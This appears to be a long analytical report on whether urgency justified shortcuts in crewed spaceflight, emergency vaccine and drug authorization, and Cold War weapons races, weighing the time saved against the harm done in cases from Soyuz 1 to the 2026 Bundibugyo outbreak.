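Another uncrewed flight was the obvious next step, but most of the designers and engineers recommended flying with a crew. Ivan Prudnikov, a senior designer, objected that the improved heat shield needed more testing. He and at least two other officials were outvoted at various meetings. In March, General Nikolai Kamanin, who was in charge of cosmonaut training, told Warsaw Radio that haste had killed the Apollo crew and that the Soviet Union was in no such hurry. In mid-April he wrote in his diary that he was not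 fully confident of success but had no strong enough reason to object.

Soyuz 1 took off on 23 April. One of its two solar panels failed to open, leaving it short of power, and a sensor needed for steering had fogged up. Controllers cancelled Soyuz 2 and told Komarov to come home. After an automatic attempt to return failed, he lined up the spacecraft by hand, using a procedure he had never practised, and fired the engine correctly.

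The capsule was supposed to release a small parachute, which would pull out the main one. The Space Review recounts the official explanation for why this failed. The main parachute's container was surrounded by cabin air at normal pressure. When the container opened high above the ground, the pressure inside it dropped, and the cabin air squeezed the container's walls against the parachute, so the small parachute could not pull it free. The reserve parachute then came out but tangled with the small one, which was still attached. The capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres per hour, killing Komarov.

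The engineer Boris Chertok later described an unofficial explanation that workers had baked the capsule's heat-resistant coating without fitting the parachute containers' covers, which left the inside walls rough and sticky. Some factory workers angrily denied this. Vasily Mishin, who headed the design bureau, believed for years that someone had packed the parachute badly. If either the pressure or the sticky walls caused the jam, Soyuz 2 probably had the same fault, so the broken solar panel may have saved three lives by keeping Soyuz 2 on the ground.

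None of the dissenters had thought of the parachute, which had passed at least four drop tests. But the three uncrewed flights hadn't tested it under the right conditions, because two of the craft never got as far as using it and the hole in the third let air out of the cabin, removing the pressure difference. The next uncrewed flight to return intact would have been the first full test.

An uncrewed flight might still have missed the parachute fault. If the parachute had jammed half the time, all four drop tests would have succeeded only one time in 16, so probably either the fault was less common than that or the tests did not reproduce it. Even so, an uncrewed flight could have revealed the other faults, and Komarov would not have been on board if the parachute had jammed.

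The deadline matters more for Soyuz 1 than for the Apollo fire, because the Soyuz managers knowingly went ahead without a successful test flight. Victor Yevsikov, an engineer who worked on the heat shield, said the Communist Party ordered the launch although the designers knew the craft was not ready. His account, quoted in Amusing Planet's *Vladimir Komarov* (2021), mentions four uncrewed tests, but the archives show three. Mishin, who had reason to defend his own approval of the flight, complained in 1990 of constant pressure from above but denied that it caused mistakes. Many engineers also voted to go ahead, so the politicians cannot bear all the blame.

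### Stories about Komarov

On 14 April, technical heads reported at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft to the commission in charge of the flight, according to The Space Review, so the managers knew that the craft had many problems. A popular but less well-supported account says that Yuri Gagarin, the first man in space, and a group of technicians found 203 faults and listed them in a ten-page memo, which Gagarin gave to a friend in the KGB. Amusing Planet repeats this story as fact, but IFLScience's *The Final Words of Cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov* traces the figure to the book *Starman* and calls the claims heavily disputed.

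Nothing in the recordings supports another story, in which Komarov cursed the engineers as he fell or said goodbye to his weeping wife by radio. The Space Review quotes him as worrying before his descent that he might not have enough time to line up the craft, and later as saying that he felt excellent. His last known words were thanks to everyone and a garbled report that the spacecraft's sections had separated. The main radio antennas for the descent were on the parachute lines and could not work unless a parachute opened. Nobody was within range of the only other antenna, and the fire after the crash destroyed his tape recorder.

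### The delay and the redesign

The first crewed Apollo flight, Apollo 7, took off on 11 October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire. By then NASA had removed or shielded most of the flammable material, protected the wiring better and fitted a single hatch that opened outwards within seconds. It kept pure oxygen at 5 psi in space, because a mixture of gases carried its own risks, but switched to 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen on the launch pad. It also classed every test in pure oxygen as hazardous and set up a flight safety office independent of the programme managers.

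In May 1967 NASA estimated that the programme would cost $472 million more than it had forecast in 1966, an increase of about 2%, mostly because of the longer schedule. The Moon landing probably slipped by much less than 20 months, because the lunar module and the Saturn V rocket were also late and the pause gave their builders time to catch up. The Soviet Union waited 18 months before launching another cosmonaut, and in that time it flew the uncrewed tests it had skipped.

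### Apollo 8

In August 1968, before the redesigned capsule had carried anyone, the Apollo spacecraft manager George Low proposed sending a crew around the Moon in December. The lunar module was not ready for its planned test, and American intelligence had suggested that the Soviet Union might soon send cosmonauts around the Moon. The crew would fly on the third Saturn V, which NASA had scheduled for another uncrewed test. On the second Saturn V's flight in April, the rocket had shaken violently, two engines had shut down early and a third had failed to restart.

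Low's proposal was therefore hurried too, but NASA set conditions before accepting it. Engineers traced the rocket's faults and tested the repairs on the ground. Managers and contractors reviewed the plan, and NASA put off the final decision until Apollo 7 had tested the capsule in orbit for eleven days. If that flight had gone badly, Apollo 8 could have stayed close to Earth. NASA approved the Moon flight in November, and in December Borman, James Lovell and William Anders orbited the Moon ten times and returned safely.

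Apollo 8's success does not show that the risk was small. In 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, and the crew survived by using the lunar module as a lifeboat. Apollo 8 carried no lunar module, so the same explosion would probably have killed its crew. NASA and the astronauts also knew they would depend on a single engine to leave lunar orbit, and accepted that risk after examining it.

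## How much evidence is given up when medicines are authorized in an emergency?

Regulators in an epidemic have a better reason to hurry than most of the officials in the earlier cases, because people can die if a vaccine is late. A late Moon landing, for example, would have hurt the prestige of the United States. But regulators' mistakes can also harm more people, because vaccines are given to healthy people, sometimes millions of them.

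### Three hurried vaccines

When the United States entered the Second World War, the Army vaccinated its soldiers against yellow fever, partly because it feared that Japan might use the virus as a weapon. The Rockefeller Foundation made the vaccine and stabilised it with human blood serum, some of which contained hepatitis B. About 50,000 soldiers fell ill in 1942, and *Medical Virology of Hepatitis B* reports that another 280,000 were probably infected without anyone noticing, for a total of 330,000. *The Absence of Yellow Fever in Asia* gives only about 27,000 cases of hepatitis.

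Blood tests some 40 years later, described in *Aspects on the history of transmission and favor of distribution of viruses*, provide the evidence for the hidden infections. Of 171 men who had received serum-based vaccine without developing jaundice, 120 had antibodies showing a past infection, compared with 13 of 205 men who had received a serum-free vaccine. Most infected men had recovered fully, and of the 216 who had been jaundiced, one still carried the virus.

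Doctors had reason to distrust human serum. *The Heat Stability of Hepatitis B Virus* cites a physician's 1885 report of jaundice in 191 men at a Bremen shipyard after a smallpox vaccination that used human lymph. Yellow fever vaccine had already caused several smaller outbreaks of hepatitis, and the foundation's own laboratory in Brazil had stopped adding serum by 1940. The Army quickly changed to a serum-free vaccine once its soldiers fell ill, so it could probably have switched earlier with a few months' delay, and Japan turned out not to have the yellow fever virus.

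On 12 April 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked, and the US government licensed it within hours, according to *‘Injections-While-You-Dance’*. The vaccine was poliovirus killed with formaldehyde, but some batches from Cutter Laboratories in California still contained live virus. Children received about 120,000 contaminated doses. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* counts 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths, including people who caught the virus from a vaccinated child. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the number permanently disabled at 200.

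Cutter's batches had passed the required safety tests, but the government had weakened them. For the 1954 field trial, manufacturers had to make eleven batches in a row without live virus, and outside laboratories repeated their tests. The licensing rules dropped the consecutive-batch requirement and relied largely on the manufacturers' own tests. Cutter had discarded about a third of its batches because they contained live virus, and did not have to tell anyone. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had seen Cutter's vaccine paralyse monkeys in 1954, but her warning never reached the committee that recommended the licence. Treanor (2006) adds in *The Cutter Incident*, a review of a book by Paul Offit, that the manufacturers did not fully understand how to kill the virus.

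The government suspended polio vaccination in early May and began releasing vaccine again the same month under stricter tests. Running the missing checks from the start would therefore have delayed vaccination by a few weeks in spring, before the summer polio season.

**Swine flu, 1976.** In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 had no antibodies against it. Sencer and Millar (2006) recount the decision to vaccinate the whole country in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. Both worked on the programme, and Sencer directed the government's Center for Disease Control. Manufacturers grew influenza vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters for the season. Once they had done so, they could not have resumed production for several months.

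The 1976 swine flu vaccine was grown in fertilized eggs, and the limited availability of roosters created a deadline for making it, but not for injecting it. One member of the official advisory committee wanted to stockpile the doses. President Ford chose to offer them to everyone, and injections began that autumn although the virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix. The programme ran the largest trials of influenza vaccine up to that time, but it did not include a second decision on whether to start injecting people when there was still no epidemic.

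Sencer and his colleagues feared that the virus would spread faster than they could vaccinate. The fear was reasonable, because they reached 45 million people in ten weeks, and at that pace vaccinating the whole population of about 218 million would have taken 48 weeks. But some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. According to *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination*, the 1976 vaccine caused about ten extra cases per million vaccinations, and 3–10% of people with the syndrome die. That implies about 450 extra cases and 14 to 45 deaths. Officials stopped the campaign on 16 December, and no pandemic occurred.

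Sencer and Millar still think it "better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction". Sencer lost his job over the programme, so he had reason to defend it. Even so, the argument is sound for manufacturing, where overreacting cost only money, though it is weaker for the injections.

### The Gulf War and consent

During the Gulf War, American commanders expected Iraq to use nerve gas and biological weapons. Two of the available protections were not approved for this use: pyridostigmine, a pill taken before exposure to nerve gas, and a vaccine against botulinum toxin. The ordinary rules for experimental drugs required each soldier's informed consent. In December 1990 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, adopted a rule that let the military give such drugs without consent when obtaining it was "not feasible" in combat.

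About 250,000 troops took the pills. Like the soldiers the Army had used as test subjects in its gas chambers, they had no clear right to refuse, although the pills were given to protect them. Iraq did not attack with gas. The military kept poor records of who had taken what, which later made it harder to find out whether the pills had contributed to veterans' chronic illnesses. In 1998 Congress made the President the only official who could waive the consent requirement.

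### What "may be effective" means

After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, officials wanted a legal way to give unapproved medicines to large numbers of people. Congress created one, the emergency use authorization, in the Project BioShield Act of 2004. According to an early FDA draft guidance, the authorization applied to emergencies involving a heightened risk of attack on the public or the armed forces. It now covers natural epidemics too.

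The health secretary first has to declare that circumstances justify emergency use. The FDA can then authorize a product if:

- the disease or condition is serious or life-threatening
- it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective"
- the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks
- no adequate, approved alternative is available.

For ordinary approval, a company needs "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies, which usually means one or two large randomised trials. Under the FDA's guidance, emergency authorization requires "a lower level of evidence" (quoted in Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021), and FDLI (2021) likewise contrasts it with the strict standard for approval. Patients must be told that the product is unapproved and that they can refuse it, although the President can waive the right to refuse for troops.

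The legal standard, "may be effective", is only a minimum. The FDA can accept a laboratory result and a few case reports, or it can require a trial with 40,000 people. It did both in 2020, so how much evidence was given up depended much more on the officials applying the law than on its wording.

Medicines can be authorized before an emergency happens if there is a significant potential for one, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*. A 2017 law, summarised by MHSRS, a military medical conference, extended the power to life-threatening risks to troops from ordinary weapons. On 31 August 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., used this provision to allow emergency authorization of drugs for moderate to severe pain in wounded troops, according to ASPR's *Declaration That Circumstances Exist Justifying an Authorization Pursuant to Section 564* (2026). After a declaration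 in August 2025 about the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living flesh, the FDA also authorized treatments for dogs and cats because the treatments "may be effective".

### COVID-19 vaccines

Vaccines usually take years to develop. Pfizer's and Moderna's COVID-19 vaccines went from a published virus genome to authorization in eleven months, mostly because the companies and governments overlapped steps they usually do in sequence.

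| Step | What changed in 2020 | Who bore the added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Some ran alongside the first human trial | Volunteers |
| Human trials | Large trials began while the first volunteers were still in follow-up | Volunteers |
| Manufacturing | Began before the results | Governments and investors |
| Review by the FDA | Began before all the data had arrived, and took three weeks after Pfizer applied | Little added risk |
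| Follow-up before use | Median of two months instead of about six | People vaccinated early |

Only the last change left the public with less evidence. Building factories early, like ordering the B-29 from blueprints, mainly risked money. Earlier research on related coronaviruses and on mRNA, the genetic material in both vaccines, also saved a lot of time.

The trials were as large as those for many ordinary vaccines, or larger. In each, about half the participants received a placebo:

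| Vaccine | Participants | Cases among the vaccinated | Cases in the placebo group | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 43,500 | 8 | 162 | 95% |
| Moderna | 30,400 | 11 | 185 | 94% |
| Johnson & Johnson | 43,800 | 116 | 348 | 67% |

The cases in the third trial are moderate to severe ones. Efficacy is the share of cases that the vaccine prevented. When the two groups are about the same size, it is one minus the ratio of cases, so for Pfizer:

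1 − 8 ÷ 162 ≈ 0.95

President Trump wanted a Covid-19 vaccine before the election of 3 November 2020. The FDA planned to require that at least half of a trial's participants be followed for two months after their last dose before it authorized one. It chose two months because most serious reactions to vaccines, including Guillain-Barré syndrome, begin within about six weeks. The White House held up the guidance because the rule made authorization before the election practically impossible. On 6 October the FDA published the requirement anyway, in documents for its outside advisers. The White House then cleared the guidance, though Trump called the rule a "political hit job".

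Pfizer announced its first efficacy result on 9 November and applied for authorization on 20 November, after reaching the two-month mark. The rule therefore delayed its application by eleven days at most. In December about 5,000 residents of American nursing homes were dying of COVID-19 each week, so an eleven-day delay could have led to thousands of deaths if enough doses were ready. The delay also gave the FDA reasonable evidence that the vaccine did not cause any common serious reaction in the weeks after vaccination, and allowed it to tell a wary public that it had not given in to the President.

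The authorization also cut short the comparison with placebo. Once the vaccines were available, the companies offered them to the placebo group, because leaving those people unprotected would have been hard to justify. Within months few participants remained unvaccinated, and researchers had to study long-term protection and harm by less reliable methods. Pfizer's vaccine received full approval in August 2021, with about six months of follow-up for many participants.

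After mRNA vaccines were authorized, doctors found that they can in rare cases cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men and teenage boys. Among American boys aged 12 to 15, there were about 71 reported cases per million second doses of Pfizer's vaccine. Pfizer's trial in that age group vaccinated about 1,130 children, roughly half of them boys. At the reported rate, it would take about 25 such trials to find one case. Most patients recovered quickly.

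Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused a dangerous combination of blood clots and low platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, in about three people per million. The government paused its use for ten days in April 2021 after six cases. By the time the FDA restricted the vaccine in May 2022, it had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths. At three cases per million, the trial, with about 22,000 people in the vaccine group, had only about a 7% chance of including even one case. The trial had too few people to detect the problem reliably, and an extra four months of follow-up would not have changed this. Monitoring during the rollout was the only practical way to find harms this rare, as it had been for Guillain-Barré syndrome in 1976.

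Claims about deaths in children are less settled. In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's chief vaccine regulator, told staff in a memo that COVID-19 vaccination had killed at least ten children. The memo did not include the case details that outsiders would need to check the claim.

Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year, or 19.8 million when they included COVID-19 deaths that official counts had missed. In 2025 John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated only 2.5 million through October 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. Both estimates depend on how many people would have died without vaccines, which nobody could observe. Ioannidis assumed that infection was much less deadly on average and that the vaccines protected less well against the Omicron variant. Watson's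 model did not allow for people becoming more cautious or governments adding restrictions if deaths had soared without vaccines.

Even by the lower estimate, vaccines saved one life for every 5,400 doses, while clots from Johnson & Johnson's vaccine killed about one person for every two million doses. But Ioannidis estimates that about 90% of the people saved were over 60 and almost none were children. The case for accepting less evidence was therefore very strong for older people but much weaker for a healthy teenage boy.

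The emergency rules have lasted far longer than the shortage of evidence. The FDA revoked the remaining emergency authorizations for COVID-19 vaccines on 27 August 2025, while approving vaccines for people at higher risk, according to RAPS (2025). For other products, the end dates are 26 December 2026 for devices and 29 June 2027 for drugs and biological products, according to Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026). By then the declaration for drugs, issued in March 2020, will have been in force for more than seven years.

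### Hydroxychloroquine and the RECOVERY trial

On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with COVID-19. The drug had blocked the virus in laboratory dishes, and a French study of 36 patients had reported that it cleared the virus from the nose faster. The study did not assign patients to treatment at random, and the journal retracted it in 2024. Trump had promoted the drug in public. The authorization was meant for patients who could not join a trial, but it did not require a comparison group.

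Nine days earlier, doctors in Britain had enrolled the first patient in RECOVERY, a trial that eventually ran at nearly every large hospital in the country. Its organisers at the University of Oxford kept it simple enough for exhausted staff to carry out. A computer randomly assigned each consenting patient to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several drugs, and the main question was whether the patient was alive 28 days later.

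On 5 June, 78 days after the first patient joined, the trial's organisers announced that hydroxychloroquine did not work. In the final count, 27.0% of 1,561 patients given the drug died, compared with 25.0% of 3,155 given usual care. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result ruled out a large benefit. The FDA revoked its authorization on 15 June, after 79 days. Authorizing the drug first had saved no time, because the trial took about as long to produce an answer as the authorization lasted.

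The same trial found a treatment that did work. On 16 June its organisers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths:

| Patients | Died with dexamethasone | Died with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Receiving oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Not receiving oxygen | 17.8% | 14.0% |

Many doctors had been wary of steroids because they suppress the immune system. The trial showed that dexamethasone, a steroid, helped the sickest patients, though it may harm those with the mildest cases. Doctors could hardly have discovered this by trying the drug on one patient after another. The National Health Service in England later estimated that dexamethasone had saved about a million lives worldwide by March 2021.

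The United States missed a similar opportunity with plasma from recovered Covid patients. By August 2020 more than 70,000 Americans had received it through a programme without a control group, and the FDA authorized it that month. The RECOVERY trial, which randomly assigned about 11,600 patients to receive plasma or usual care, later found that 24% of each group died. If the American programme had used a lottery to decide who received plasma while it was scarce, it could have shown reliably by that summer whether the treatment worked.

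### The Ebola ring trial

Randomised trials are harder to defend when a disease kills about half of those who catch it. In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, many doctors objected to withholding a possible treatment from dying patients to create a comparison group. The National Academies note that vaccine trials posed a different problem because participants were presumably not infected and so not in immediate danger of death.

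In 2015 researchers in Guinea used a trial design that offered every participant the Ebola vaccine. When someone fell ill, the team listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, a group called a "ring". The team then randomly chose whether to offer the ring vaccination at once or 21 days later. The vaccine therefore went first to the people most likely to catch Ebola, so the trial needed far fewer participants than one in the general population.

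The researchers excluded cases from the first ten days, since some people were already infected and the vaccine needed time to work. After that, none of the people vaccinated right away fell ill, while 16 people did in the rings that had to wait. The estimated efficacy was 100%, but with only 16 cases, the true figure could have been as low as 69%. The researchers had interim results within about four months and then stopped delaying vaccination for anyone.

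Health workers used the vaccine, later sold as Ervebo, in the Congolese outbreak of 2018–2020. Of 303,171 vaccinated people who were followed up, 434 developed Ebola, including those who fell ill before the vaccine could take effect (NEJM Journal Watch). In 2025, researchers in Uganda began a ring trial of another vaccine, against the Sudan species of the virus, four days after the government declared an outbreak. The team first asked the community for permission to approach it, then traced everyone who had met the patient in the previous 21 days (Global Health NOW, 2025).

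### When waiting kills more people than the product

The cost of waiting depends on how many people would die of the disease in the meantime, how well the product works and whether doses are ready. Suppose that a million doses of a vaccine are in the warehouse and that it prevents 90% of deaths. A regulator considers another month of safety follow-up. The death rates here are made up but realistic for a severe epidemic:

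| Who would get the doses | Deaths from the disease in a month | Deaths caused by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 1,000 | 900 |
| Young adults | 10 | 9 |
| Anyone, if there is no epidemic | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose the vaccine is harmful. At ten cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome per million, with 3–10% of them fatal, the 1976 vaccine would kill at most one person per million. Cutter's vaccine was given to about 400,000 people and led to ten deaths, or 25 per million. For older people, even a vaccine as dangerous as Cutter's would kill far fewer than a month's wait. For young adults, it would kill nearly three times as many as the wait. In 1976 there was no epidemic, so any harm from the vaccine was too much.

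The chance that the product works matters just as much. If it is only one in ten, as it might be for a drug that has shown promise only in a laboratory, a month's wait for older people leads to an average of 90 additional deaths instead of 900. Using the drug widely may also stop anyone from finding out that it is useless. This is the main reason to insist on an efficacy trial even when people are dying, and to be more flexible about long follow-up afterwards.

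Waiting helps only if it would reveal a problem. Cutter's vaccine paralysed children within 4 to 10 days, so a short delay with good monitoring would have exposed the fault. Another month of a trial with 20,000 vaccinated people would probably not have revealed the Guillain-Barré risk, because a group that size would have only 0.2 extra cases on average.

Regulators face this choice again in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, another relative of Ebola, on 15 May 2026. No approved vaccine exists for it. UCLA Fielding School of Public Health (2026) reports that people who had received Ervebo showed an immune response to the virus, but does not report whether they were protected. According to Clinical Trials Arena, experts advising the World Health Organization had no safety concerns about testing Ervebo. They warned that it might do little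 to prevent illness or transmission, though it might prevent deaths.

By early September the outbreak had killed 2,786 people, and the World Health Organization still recommended Ervebo only within research, according to Shroff (2026), in *Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak surpasses 5,700 cases without a validated vaccine*. *Reconsidering the rVSVΔG-ZEBOV-GP vaccine during the 2026 Bundibugyo virus outbreak*, a comment in a medical journal that July, had argued for giving it to selected high-risk groups while measuring how well it worked. Doctors Without Borders' *MSF calls for broader access to ERVEBO vaccine during Ebola outbreak* makes a similar case. The first trial participant received the vaccine on 26 October (Epicentre, *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC*, 2026), 164 days after the declaration.

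Deaths had reached 6,082 by 29 November, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026), 3,296 more than in early September. If wide use of Ervebo from the summer had prevented one in ten of those additional deaths, it would have saved about 330 people. The vaccine would have to kill about one in 900 of 300,000 recipients to do as much harm, which its safety record practically rules out. But if it does not protect against this virus, it would have saved nobody, and people who trusted it might have taken fewer precautions.

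Doctors could have used Ervebo and tested it at the same time. The World Health Organization already had a stockpile, and a ring trial would have given the vaccine to half the rings immediately and to the rest three weeks later. In October allAfrica's *African, European Regulators Push Ebola Vaccine Trials* (2026) reported joint guidance from African and European regulators on moving vaccines through trials without unnecessary delay. The Ugandan researchers started their trial in four days because they had prepared the vaccine and the trial plan before the outbreak.

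## Was the urgency real, and did the shortcuts save time?

Urgency excuses a shortcut only if the threat was about as close as officials believed and skipping the precaution produced the result sooner. For example, the United States was still at war with Japan in July 1945, but officials could have warned the ranchers near the Trinity site without delaying the test.

### The race with Germany

Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, argues that the United States twice raced against a rival that was not racing. It built the atomic bomb because it feared a German one, but Germany decided in June 1942 against a large bomb programme. It later hurried to build long-range missiles because it feared a Soviet lead, although the Soviet Union had decided in 1958 against a rapid build-up. Belfield guesses that these mistakes brought the bomb forward by perhaps ten years and the missiles by about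 five.

There is strong evidence that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, compare what the Manhattan Project needed with what Germany had. They conclude that a uranium bomb was out of reach, and that a few plutonium bombs were barely possible if a determined programme had begun by about mid-1940. No such programme began. Germany spent an estimated 10 million marks on its nuclear project during the war, compared with 2 billion on the V-2 rocket. In the winter of 1941–42, when the invasion of Russia was going badly, the army returned the nuclear project to a research council because the project would not produce a weapon in time.

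Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, insists that the German work was a weapons programme. The dispute is mostly about what the physicists intended and how hard they tried, since Walker agrees that Germany never made the huge industrial effort a bomb required. The decision may have been more gradual than Belfield's single date suggests. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* reports only that by the end of 1942 Germany had judged a bomb unlikely to succeed. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, describes autumn 1941 to mid-1942 as the turning point for both countries, when Germany concluded that a bomb would take too long just as the Americans were expanding their project.

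Ord thinks racing was reasonable given what the Allies knew. German chemists had discovered fission, and Germany had backed nuclear research early and had enough industry for a large project. According to the Nuclear Museum, many people believed Germany might be two years ahead. Ord concedes that signs of the American project slightly accelerated the German one. Belfield hardly disagrees with Ord about the decision to start, since he accepts that the scientists were arguably right to join.

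The Allies' limited effort to check on Germany afterwards is harder to defend. They repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water for its reactor experiments, yet Ord finds that they spied surprisingly little on the project itself. Some evidence was available in libraries. German physicists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, which suggests that they had time for other work. Rudolf Peierls read the journals in Britain for the first few years and found them reassuring. In March 1944 Oppenheimer noticed a German paper that implied its authors were far behind, but he warned that it might be a deception.

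Published papers were a good reason to look harder at Germany's progress toward a bomb, though they could not have justified stopping the Manhattan Project on their own. Years later, an American intelligence mission called Alsos followed the troops into Europe. By November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon.

### Why most scientists stayed

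Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled having doubts for some time but staying because the Germans might find a shortcut. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear General Groves say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When he learned late that year that Germany had given up its effort to build a bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

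Holdren's *Retrospective* calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed in building a bomb. *Rotblat Account* says that security officers produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of spying. He showed that much of it was invented, but the intelligence chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland.

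Rotblat's colleagues most often told him they stayed out of curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work. This was his own judgment of people he disagreed with, and he could not discuss his decision to leave with them at the time.

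According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Building the Bomb*, Oppenheimer gave doubters another argument. He said that if the war ended with the bomb still secret, the next war would begin with a surprise atomic attack, so they had to continue at least as far as a test. Hans Bethe, however, testified at a 1954 hearing that he and his colleagues began thinking about the moral implications only when the bomb fell on Japan (transcript in Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

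Of all these reasons, only the war with Japan justified hurrying, and its urgency differed from that of the race with Germany. A rival that finishes first may gain a decisive advantage overnight, whereas each extra day of war adds roughly another day's deaths, including about 75 Americans. Germany had been out of the war for nearly ten weeks by the time of the Trinity test, which Groves wanted before the Potsdam conference.

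### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American officials came to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have enough missiles to destroy most American bombers on the ground. A 1959 intelligence estimate predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 long-range missiles ready on launchers by mid-1961.

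In September 1961 a new estimate, printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the number of launchers at 10 to 25, which made the earlier forecast about 6 to 20 times too high. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, later wrote that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles and the United States about forty. Belfield dates the correction to June 1961, but the September estimate revised one issued that June.

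The same document infers that Soviet leaders decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles while developing a better type. This postponed the buildup, and a later State Department document estimates 205 to 235 long-range launchers in mid-1964. The Soviet Union already had another 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. Belfield is right that the missile gap did not exist, but the Soviet Union was still competing.

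The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the old forecasts "reasonable, although erroneous". The CIA's *Talking Paper on Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) adds that the estimates contributed to the scare but did not cause it. It attributes the scare to the shock of the Soviet successes in 1957 and to public comparisons of expected Soviet missiles with planned American ones. The agency was judging its own work, but its defence is fair for the first years, when it could see little of Soviet territory. The defence is weaker from April 1960, when a group of intelligence officers reported only one operational site, the test range at Tyuratam. The official estimate did not fall that far for another 17 months, and even then the Air Force still estimated about 50 launchers.

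Belfield also mentions a "bomber gap" in the 1950s and the Soviet germ weapons programme of the 1970s, which was partly a response to an American programme that President Nixon had already ended. These are all examples of mistaken races, so they don't show how often such fears are wrong. Governments also underestimate rivals. American experts thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to have an atomic bomb before 1953, but it tested one in 1949.

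### Real, exaggerated and absent threats

Soviet records and memoirs that became public from the late 1980s show that the Moon race was real but less close than it looked. The Soviet government approved a landing only in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy announced his goal. Its Moon rocket, the N1, first flew two years after the Apollo 1 fire, and all four of its test flights failed. NASA could therefore pause crewed flights for 20 months after the fire and still land first. The Soviet Union was closer to sending people around the Moon without landing. In September 1968 Zond 5 carried tortoises around the Moon and back, but the next craft lost cabin pressure and crashed.

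| Case | Feared threat | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried aircraft and pilot training | Defeat or a longer war | Real |
| Mustard gas tests | Gas attacks on American troops | Real, but no attack came |
| Atomic bomb, 1942–44 | A German bomb | Exaggerated |
| Trinity test, July 1945 | A German bomb | Absent, though the war with Japan was real |
| Nevada test site | Soviet weapons and a shortage of ships for Pacific tests | Soviet weapons real, shortage already over |
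| Missile gap | A Soviet first strike | Exaggerated |
| Apollo 1 | A Soviet Moon landing | Exaggerated |
| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | A pandemic | Absent |
| COVID-19 and Ebola vaccines | Deaths from an epidemic | Real |

These judgments are made with hindsight. The officials behind the swine flu programme could not know that the virus would disappear, and a decision is not unreasonable just because the threat never materialised.

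### Time saved and time lost

The records allow a rough comparison for some of the shortcuts:

| Shortcut | Time saved | Time lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Flying the B-29 before reducing its fire hazards | At most a few months | Several months |
| Dissolving Hanford's fuel early | About 53 days, once | None |
| Firing Trinity in doubtful weather | 2–5 days | None |
| Licensing polio vaccine with weaker tests | A few weeks | A few weeks |
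| Using the Apollo 1 cabin without a full-scale fire test | Little or none | Up to 20 months |
| Flying Soyuz 1 without a successful uncrewed test | Probably some months | 18 months |

The last column overstates the time lost to the two spacecraft accidents, because both programmes used the pause for work they needed to do anyway. The selection of cases also favours failures, since most of these shortcuts are well known because they went wrong. Apollo 8 was also hurried, but it lost no time.

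Hanford and Trinity lost no time to their shortcuts because the harm fell on people living nearby. Contaminated milk does not stop a plutonium plant the way a spacecraft fire stops a space programme. Lawsuits by ranchers and downwinders did little to slow the weapons programme, since they came after the fallout and failed.

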